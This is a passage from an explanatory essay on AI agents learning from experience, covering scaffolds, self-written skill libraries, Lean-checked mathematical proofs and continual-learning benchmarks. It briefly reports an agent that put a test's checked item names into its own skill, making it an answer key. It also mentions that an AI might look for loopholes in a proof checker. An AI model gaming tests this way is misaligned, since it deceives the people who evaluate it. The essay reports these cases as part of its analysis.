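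On average across many systems, the choice of model affects performance much more than the choice of scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in ability on SWE-bench Verified to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. These shares are rough because they come from ten models and ten scaffolds, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, over a range of benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. These figures describe scaffolds that people use, most of which already let a model run code and see the results, so they don't measure how a model would perform without a scaffold.

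The same caution applies to the most careful comparison of products. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Readers had suggested that METR's general-purpose scaffolds must be holding models back, given how much effort companies put into Claude Code and Codex, so METR tested both. It resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a bare loop of acting and reading the result, in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more complicated Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

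Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from Claude Code in one comparison and showed no detectable gain in the other. The two comparisons used different tasks and tested Claude Code against different scaffolds. METR also notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests ran without a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. A model in a simple loop that keeps its history may already have most of what it needs, which would fit the ARC-AGI-3 results.

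### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores can support either answer. The gap between the best scores in the two setups fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra had only 30 points left to gain. The two settings gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 29% of the possible improvement, and gave both later models practically 100%.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and its results are just as mixed. When the pass mark was 80% of a task's credit, stronger models varied less across scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Perhaps strong models earn most of the credit in any scaffold, but the scaffold still affects whether they earn the rest.

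Individual scaffold gains tend to disappear because developers build them into the next model. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3. OpenAI later trained o1 to reason this way by itself, and a prompt asking for it now adds much less. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to keep being built into models. The behaviour then gets training feedback and no longer shows up as a gain from the scaffold. The total gain from scaffolds will shrink only if people run out of new ideas faster than models become able to use them, and Davidson and colleagues left open in 2023 whether that will happen.

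### Who does the selecting

Most of these improvements came from people. OpenAI's staff read the records, noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not retaining its plans, and changed two settings. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 differed from a general one partly in how it sorted observations by level and attempt and in its rule about when to restart. Both agents had the same information about levels and restarts, but a person had decided how the specialised one should use it.

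ARC Prize's competitions did this on a large scale. Across the two contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, and the winners had to publish their code. ARC Prize notes that the winning entry for a mid-year prize worked much like the Duke harness, with a small model that played by writing and running Python. The competitions had all three of Byrnes's ingredients: people generated the ideas, selection was by score, and published code let the good ideas accumulate. The models contributed very little of this, so it is not self-improvement as Ren and colleagues use the term.

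Gains from scaffolds are easier to oversee, at least in principle, than those Soares had in mind, because someone wrote each change and can test the result. But that person need not work for the model's developer. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, while a new scaffold may cost almost nothing, so many more people can extend what a model does than can train one.

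Within a single game, the model does the selecting itself. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG on a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find its way through the maze, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had told it to build these tools, and the results in the game showed which ones worked.

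## Agents that write their own skills: Voyager and its successors

GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that helped it play the maze game. A system that kept such programs and built later ones from them would come closer to how human culture builds on know-how. Developers call such a stored procedure a skill, and it can be a program, a page of instructions or both. Byrnes's three ingredients (generation, selection and accumulation) are a useful test of these systems, because a system can fill a folder with skills that nobody has checked and that no later skill uses.

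### Voyager (2023)

The best-known early example played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Better tools give access to better materials: a wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron and an iron one can mine diamonds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected the game to GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed. The model received the state of the game as text and controlled its character through ready-made commands, so it did not have to process images or steer every movement. The agent worked in a cycle:

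1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel. Its prompt includes a general aim (to discover as many different things as possible), the character's possessions and surroundings, and lists of finished and failed tasks.
2. The scaffold fetches the five stored programs that seem most relevant.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program for the task, with instructions to make it general enough for later programs to reuse.
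4. The scaffold runs the program and collects any error messages. The first shovel program fails because the character needs two more sticks, and making sticks takes planks that it doesn't have.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges from the state of the game whether the task is complete, and suggests a remedy if it isn't.
6. GPT-4 revises the program, here by adding lines that first collect the wood. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
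7. If the program succeeds, the scaffold stores it with a short description, which it uses to find the program later.

In 160 rounds of writing and running code, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues adapted those agents to Minecraft themselves, since none was designed for it. The strongest was AutoGPT, which splits a goal into smaller goals. The table gives the average number of rounds each system needed to make its first tool of each kind.

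| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager made wooden tools about 15 times faster than AutoGPT, but it was almost as fast without its skill library, so most of that lead came from other parts of the scaffold. The library mattered more later on, when the number of new items tended to level off without it. The diamond result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the library made no difference and each run had a one-in-three chance of success, three runs without it would all fail about 30% of the time.

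Wang and colleagues ran a better test, in which the character started in a new world with no possessions and had four new tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but the library reduced the average number of rounds needed from 26 to 36, depending on the task, to 18 to 21. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when they gave it Voyager's library. The stored programs therefore worked in a new world and for a different agent, though they mostly just saved Voyager time.

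Voyager had all three of Byrnes's ingredients in a simple form. GPT-4 generated the programs, and new programs could call old ones. For selection, GPT-4 used the game's record of what the character was carrying to judge whether a program had succeeded. It sometimes judged wrongly, for example by not recognising spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. Still, removing this check reduced the number of items found by 73%. Choosing tasks at random reduced it by 93%, because many were too hard for the character at that point.

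Training never scored GPT-4 on these programs, but it did teach the model a lot about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues relied on that knowledge to choose sensible tasks. Voyager had to work out how to make a diamond pickaxe in code, but it did not have to discover that diamond pickaxes existed or were worth having. The game also has a limited number of tools, so it could not show how far a skill library might grow.

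### Agentic Context Engineering: lessons in a playbook

Agents can also accumulate lessons as text. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each containing a strategy, a fact about the field or a common mistake. An entry might be that a music app returns results one page at a time, so a program has to request every page.

The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments, plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector criticises the attempt and extracts lessons, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code then merges the new entries into the playbook, updates counts of how often each entry has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates.

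The model never rewrites the whole playbook, because Zhang and colleagues saw an earlier system's score drop when it rewrote its notes. After 60 steps, that system had 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7% on a set of tasks. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the playbook on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and on two financial tasks. In the results below, the agent built its playbook from practice tasks before the test.

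| | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Playbook, with correct answers available during practice | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| Playbook, without correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |

The AppWorld agent did almost as well without the answers because its code either ran or failed, which gave the Reflector reliable feedback. One financial task, labelling terms in company accounts with 139 categories, has no such signal. When the agent updated its playbook during the test without seeing the right labels, it relied on the model's own judgment of what to add. This filled the playbook with bad advice, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Under the same conditions, the model's judgment was good enough to improve performance by 11 points on the other financial task, which involves calculations.

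Most of the gain came from the first pass through the practice tasks, which raised the AppWorld score by 14.4 points. Allowing up to five passes raised it by 17.0 in total. The later passes may have added less because repeating the same tasks left little more to learn. We can't tell from the scores whether later entries built on earlier ones, as Voyager's programs could, or only added to a list of separate tips.

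### Can models write skills as useful as people's?

In late 2025, Anthropic introduced a standard format for skills, a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. By spring 2026, public collections held about two million skills, according to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *SkillsBench* tested how much good skills help on 87 professional tasks with automatic pass-or-fail checks. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%.

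One task was to use US government data to find which river stations had flooded. Without a skill, agents passed 1.9% of the time, and they usually failed because they improvised a statistical method. With a skill that named the standard method and the functions that carry it out, they passed 68.5% of the time. Written explanations helped far more here than the Kalamang grammar did, perhaps because the models already knew the statistics and only had to learn which method to apply.

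Li and colleagues then had three systems write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly". A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| System | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
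| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three systems worse. On an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills had almost no effect, with an average loss of 1.3 points over seven configurations, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The benchmark's tasks have changed since then, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

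Li and colleagues read through some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time the agent needed for the task. In another, the agent confidently wrote in its skill that a file's measurements were in millimetres, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand, though the benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept that answer as well. In the clearest success, the agent had found the names of the items the test would check and put them in its skill, which was closer to cheating because it made the skill an answer key for that one task.

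However, the second agent never opened the skills in 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs. Bad advice in the skills therefore can't explain most of the 11-point losses in those two systems, and the cause remains unclear.

The experiment also left out most of what made Voyager work. Voyager stored a program only after running it and checking the result, whereas these agents wrote advice about tasks they had not completed and never learned whether it helped. The result is good evidence against relying on untested skills, but it provides little evidence about skills that an agent has tested.

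*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the testing. Its systems wrote a skill from one example of a task, and a separate agent then used the skill on several variants. The table shows the results for skills written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the tasks in every case.

| Source of the skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% |
| Haiku, in one attempt | 30.3% |
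| Haiku, revised after reviewing its own trial run | 26.5% |
| Haiku, revised after asking a teacher about failures | 34.0% |
| People | 74.5% |

Self-written skills helped here, but Zhong and colleagues had chosen tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one, which left much room for improvement. The best combination of method and model closed about 45% of the performance gap between having no skill and having a human-written one. Extra rounds of revision helped when the feedback came from outside, but a model that relied on its own feedback tended to drift. The teacher that gave the outside feedback could see the human-written skill, so some of the benefit came from human knowledge passed on through its hints.

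### Written skills or a record of what happened?

A skill is a summary, so it leaves out information. An agent could instead keep the full record of its earlier tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated home. At each step, the agent receives a picture and chooses from a list of actions, some of which are impossible at that moment. It first attempts two simple tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then a longer one that combines similar actions. During the longer task, its context contains either the full record of the simple tasks or a short skill that it wrote about them.

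Across eight combinations of model and scaffold, the average success rate on the longer tasks was about 8% with no experience, 35% with full records and 30% with written skills. Results varied widely between combinations, and neither form of memory was reliably better. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 52% of the tasks with full records and 26% with skills. In a scaffold called Hermes, the same model solved 16% with records and 34% with skills.

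The agents' success rate rose from 8–10% to 28–40% after a single simple task, but increasing the number of tasks to six brought no consistent further improvement. With experience, the share of their chosen actions that were impossible also fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. In the first task, the agents probably learned the simulation's conventions, such as walking to an object and looking at it before picking it up, and later tasks mostly repeated the lesson. If so, they adapted usefully but did not keep accumulating know-how.

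*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents longer to learn. It had 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, ordered from easy to hard so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could add to its skills or revise them. In the three fields where Guan and colleagues compared the methods directly, two models averaged 0.469 out of 1 when they started every task afresh, 0.585 when they kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context, and 0.582 when they also maintained a skill library.

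On average, then, the library gave no benefit beyond the record it came from. It helped with tasks that had one exact answer, where a fixed procedure is an advantage, but agents without a library usually did better on open-ended tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills tied the agents too closely to solutions that had worked before. A library might still be useful once the record is too long for the context window, because programs and short instructions take up less space.

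### What happens as a library grows

Each skill an agent adds to its library makes the right one harder to find. Guan and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, which built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. GPT-4o tended to save a narrow skill for each task, while GPT-5.3-Codex seemed to combine related experience into a general procedure. Better models may therefore accumulate more useful know-how while storing less text.

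Skills written by people have the same problem. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but by only 10 on tasks with four or more. The agents usually opened the right skills, but they had only a few to choose from on each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reused many of these tasks with a collection of 34,000 skills, and found that skills helped substantially less when agents had to pick out the useful ones themselves.

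A skill library also needs a way to remove bad skills. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, already had this difficulty. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Voyager and the playbook system automated part of that work. Voyager did not store programs that had failed, and the playbook system counted how often each entry misled the agent. Neither ran long enough to test whether such methods would keep a very large library in order. Voyager's main runs lasted 160 rounds, and even the sequences in ContinualSkillBench stopped at 100 tasks.

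## Mathematical runs in 2026: building on results for days

Mathematics is a longer test of whether the knowledge an AI system builds up for itself stays correct as it accumulates. In 2026, AI systems worked on single problems for days or weeks and proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. They also had an unusually reliable way to discard their mistakes.

### How Lean keeps true results and rejects false ones

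Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a precise statement followed by a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. Here are two very simple theorems:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0 := by omega

theorem four_even (n : Nat) : ((n + n) + (n + n)) % 2 = 0 :=
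  double_even (n + n)
```

The first theorem is that any whole number added to itself leaves no remainder when divided by 2. `omega` is a built-in procedure that finds proofs in simple arithmetic. The second theorem's proof only applies the first theorem to n + n. If a model tried to prove that n + n leaves a remainder of 1, Lean would report an error, and the model couldn't use that claim as a theorem later.

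A lemma is a theorem that helps to prove a larger one. An agent can write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a lemma's missing proof, and Lean will check the rest of the argument as if the lemma were true. The agent can therefore find out whether a lemma would be useful before trying to prove it. A finished proof must contain no placeholders.

The best-documented example of this kind of accumulation is Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians expected the translation to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude did it in 11 days, working largely autonomously and writing 13 million lines. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using shared software that recorded which results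 depended on which and helped them find finished results to reuse. Anthropic reports that Claude proved 30,300 theorems along the way and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

A chain that long would almost certainly break without a checker. Suppose each lemma has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 29,500 are right is

0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³

or about 1 in 7 trillion. With Lean, a wrong proof costs only another attempt. Even if nine attempts in ten failed, the agents would need about 295,000 attempts on average, which is a lot of computation but not an impossible amount.

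Lean checks whether a lemma is true but not whether it is worth proving, so an agent could spend 11 days proving useless facts about n + n. In the Fermat run, 97% of the theorems ended up in the final proof, probably in large part because the published literature guided the agents. The run shows that an AI system can build on thousands of its own results, but it was following an approach that people had already found.

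Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Anthropic's notes on a different proof, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), warn that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, recommends extra tests when an AI wrote the code. Lean's kernel has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through, and an AI trying to get its proof accepted might look for loopholes. Still, the check seems to help. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

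### Three new theorems

The three results that bear most directly on whether a model can go beyond its training were new to mathematics. The oldest of the three problems, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The other two come from the theory of computation.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. They thought not, and reduced the problem to one about polynomials. After T reads, the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial f in the bits of the input, with degree d of at most 2T. The influence of bit i is the average squared change in f when that bit flips:

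Infᵢ(f) = average over x of [f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)]²

They conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f. If so, an ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit and soon predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system had proved the conjecture while running a non-public Anthropic model. Swayne points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the theorem limits only reads of the data, not total computing time.

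3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found. The algorithm's running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the algorithm matters for theory rather than for practical use.

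Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work. The proof descends from a method by Stepanov for a related problem. In its simplest form, the method counts N points by constructing a polynomial of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity m at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

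mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

High multiplicity gives a strong bound, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge started from a toy case that combined two very different ideas and guided the work to a setting that resembled it. For a sum of length X, Claude then suggested chaining together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, each imitating some multiplicity. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

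The developers' and Alpöge's own accounts leave out much of what one would want to know about the runs.

| | Aaronson-Ambainis | 3-SAT | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Complete proof during the third day | 14 million output tokens, with no time given | About six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November |
| Human guidance | People later pointed the system at related problems; guidance before the proof not stated | None while the model found the core algorithm; researchers then helped improve the presentation | Alpöge chose the approach and steered the early work |
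| Stored intermediate results | Not described | Not described | 175,187 Lean files in the finished proof, with no record of the order in which they arose |
| Changes to the weights during the run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The bottom row matters because Lean's results can also be used for training. While still working on the problem, a system could retrain its model on the proofs Lean had accepted, and part of the gain would then come from changes to the weights. Without retraining, Lean only checks the model's work, much as the game's record of a character's possessions was used to check Voyager's programs.

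### Training, search and stored lemmas

A model could have reached these results by using what it learned in training, making many attempts, or building on lemmas it had proved earlier in the run. All three probably contributed, but no one can measure how much each did from the published accounts.

Training must have contributed a great deal to these results. The models' training data presumably included most of the relevant mathematics, and a developer can easily use Lean in reinforcement learning by rewarding a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof. If Anthropic did this, the models received plenty of feedback on proving theorems. That feedback could not have covered these particular theorems, because nobody had proved them before the runs, but training may well have included lemmas similar to some of their parts.

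The ideas behind these results were also largely familiar. PSI's proof uses ideas from several mathematicians, and four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work". The 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, including at least three on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems far removed from on-off switches. The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes suggested that a model could achieve a lot by combining familiar ideas in new ways, and these results look like examples of that. They don't settle the pair's argument about linear algebra, which concerned a model that had never encountered the basic concepts.

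The role of search is hardest to judge for 3-SAT, because Anthropic gives only the total of 14 million tokens. Those tokens might have been one long line of work, in which later steps used earlier ones, or a thousand separate attempts of 14,000 tokens each. If each separate attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even with nothing carried over between attempts.

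PSI's run provides slightly better evidence of accumulation. After the system found its proof, PSI gave it related open problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. Later work therefore built on at least one earlier result, though PSI does not say in its description of the run whether the system kept a library of lemmas. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what the scaffold contributed compared with the model. He was surprised that OpenAI's large release of proofs in October had not included his conjecture, since the company had surely tried it. PSI's scaffold might have made the difference, but so might the model, which came from a company other than OpenAI.

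It would help to run a stateless baseline, with the same model and number of tokens but with the lemmas deleted every few hours, and see whether the model still found the proof. None of the accounts reports such a test. For the Fermat run, simple arithmetic is almost enough to show that the agents relied on stored results they could not reread in full. Thirteen million lines of Lean come to well over a hundred million tokens, even at ten tokens a line, and no agent could plausibly have produced them all in one session and kept them in view.

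It is much less certain that finding a new idea takes this kind of accumulation. The Fermat run generated about 6 billion tokens, more than 400 times as many as Claude needed to find the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. Writing out a known argument for a computer can take far more work than having the idea. The Riemann proof had about 17 million lines when Alpöge released it on 20 November, but *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists a check of a shortened proof dated only five days later. The length of the first version may therefore be a poor guide to how many steps depended on one another.

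### What outlasted the runs

The Lean proofs themselves stayed valid after the sessions that produced them, and any person or model can import their theorems without checking them again. This makes them a more dependable form of memory than a playbook, where a bad entry can mislead the agent as long as it stays there.

A different model can also take over an unfinished proof. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes three weeks of work on a theorem about when an investor can be sure of beating the market. Claude Fable 5 wrote as much of the proof as its usage limits allowed, in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean. Claude Opus 5 then continued from the unfinished proof and Fable's notes and plans. Traytel knew little about the subject and mostly encouraged the models to keep going. The result is more than 100,000 lines long. Because the two models have different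 weights, Fable's progress must have reached Opus through the files.

Results also passed from one company's AI to another's through a person. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge, rather than an AI, saw how the result might help and took it to Claude. Science ordinarily accumulates this way, with one person finding a use for a result that someone else published.

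The accounts don't establish whether the runs made any system more capable in general, because none includes a test of whether a system did better on an unrelated problem after its success. A lemma about polynomials is useful almost only for work on polynomials. A new method of proof could help more widely, and an agent could save one as a skill. If the weights stayed fixed, the model was no better at mathematics when the run ended. Its developer could still train a later model on the published proofs, but that gain would come through training.

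### Mathematics compared with fields that have no proof checker

Lean supplies what Byrnes calls outside evidence at every step, quickly and with almost no errors. Few fields outside mathematics have a comparable check. A historian, for example, may never find out which explanation was right. The long runs are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can accumulate results when an automatic checker selects which ones to keep, but much weaker evidence that they could do so by relying on their own judgement.

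Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, finds the same limitation less comforting. After the Riemann proof, he wrote in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He is partly right, since a program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher on a benchmark. But these tests are less strict than Lean's. A higher score can come from a flaw in the benchmark, and no program can yet check whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

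The runs did require some judgement that Lean could not provide. Before a proof is finished, Lean can confirm that each lemma is true, but not that the system is getting closer to the full proof. For Fermat, the system could follow the existing literature, and for Riemann, Alpöge guided it at first. In the 3-SAT run, nobody guided the model while it found the core algorithm, so it had to either judge for itself which ideas were worth pursuing or try so many that it needed little judgement. A record of its abandoned attempts would help show which it did.

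There is also some evidence that a system selecting for truth alone can produce proofs that people struggle to understand. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. Other mathematicians complained that the proof did not explain why the hypothesis is true, in comments that Romero collected. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements, but it does not prove them and still relies on the Lean files for the inequality.

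## Continual Learning Bench: do agents improve with experience?

The accounts of the mathematical runs include no stateless baseline, so they can't show how much the systems gained from their own earlier results. *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) makes that comparison for more ordinary work, such as querying a database or forecasting furniture sales. Most of the agents improved with experience, but the best system achieved only 25.4% of the possible improvement. Special memory software mostly did worse than keeping the whole history in the context.

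### Comparing an agent with its own fresh start

Most benchmarks consist of unrelated tasks, and the agent starts each one afresh, so the score reflects what it could already do. Running the same tasks in one long session wouldn't help much, because benchmark designers deliberately make them different from one another, and the first task rarely contains anything useful for the tenth. Tests of recall over long conversations are also limited, because remembering a fact doesn't necessarily make an agent perform any better. Parth Asawa, Continual Learning Bench's lead author, made this point in a talk reported by AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers.

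A rising score over a series of related tasks is better evidence, but the later tasks may just be easier. Comparing the agent with the stateless baseline controls for this, because a task's difficulty affects both scores. The difference between the scores therefore measures the value of experience.

A series can only test whether an agent improves with experience if its tasks share something that the model can't already know. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The database has obscure column names, stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and lacks some tables for some kinds of product. It changes after question 20, for example by gaining a column of new prices while keeping the old one. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores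 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, so the normalised gain, or share of the possible improvement, is

ĝ = (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 43.6%

### Results in six kinds of work

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that the work was realistic and that memory should help. The best system overall was Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The last column gives its normalised gain in each series, calculated from the rewards in the paper.

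| Work | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales grow for each kind of product and city | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | How the tables are organised and coded | 25% |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
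| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 | Which patient traits matter in every study | 7% |
| Playing poker against predictable opponents | 120 | Each opponent's habits | 3% |

These average 25.4%, and nearly half of that comes from the furniture forecasts. The other five series average about 16%.

The furniture result is also the easiest to explain. Each year the agent receives the past year's sales from one shop and has to forecast demand in three cities. An agent that keeps the old figures soon has data from all three, while the baseline has data from only one. The score of the agent that kept them rose by the third forecast and then stayed level, because it had the missing data and little more to gain. Learning looked more cumulative in the radio series, where the agent kept adding to its map of the channels as the scans went on.

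The gains would look larger against a more realistic maximum. Nobody could get a perfect score on the database series, which requires answering every question without a query, or on the bugs, which requires fixing each one in one step. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is working on human scores for some of the series. These would give a fairer idea of how much a good learner could gain.

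### Full history against memory software

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. The simplest memory system kept the entire conversation in context. A notepad system had the model update its own notes at every step. Mem0, a memory product, extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE is the playbook system from *Agentic Context Engineering*. Claude Code and Codex each kept one long conversation and compacted it when it grew too long. The table shows average normalised gains for the two models the researchers tested most widely.

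| How the system kept its experience | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Mem0 | | 20.2% |
| Playbook (ACE) | | 8.6% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |

The margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, so full history, Mem0 and Claude Code are too close to rank. In the paper's figures, GPT-5.4 did clearly worse with either the notepad or the playbook. The playbook was also the most expensive, costing $62.80 for a full run against $18.40 for plain history. GPT-5.4 with full history earned more total reward than Mem0 and the playbook in four of the six series each, and more than the notepad in all six.

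A likely reason is that whoever writes a summary must guess what will matter later, whereas a full history keeps the details that turn out to matter. The skill libraries in the earlier tests also had trouble outperforming the records they came from. However, the longest series has only 120 tasks, and the full history of an agent that worked for months would not fit in its context window.

Notes could also make an agent perform worse than it did with no memory. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker stakes) over 120 hands when it started each hand with no memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent's style changes four times during the series. A note that the opponent never folds is useful at first, but an agent that still follows it after the style changes will lose chips.

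A furniture forecast went wrong in a similar way. After feedback on one round, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, the agent decided that it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. The two scores were almost the same and covered 75 separate predictions, so they provided very little information about bed frames. The agent had based both changes on the latest result and disregarded years of earlier data.

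The benchmark's public leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems in late November 2026, but *Continual Learning Bench* had revised the averages, some considerably. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%, not far below the 18.9% for full history, while the playbook stayed well behind at 7.7%. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 24.1%, both with full history and in Claude Code. The newest model on the list dates from April, so evidence about later models has to come from other tests.

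### Professional work in five levels

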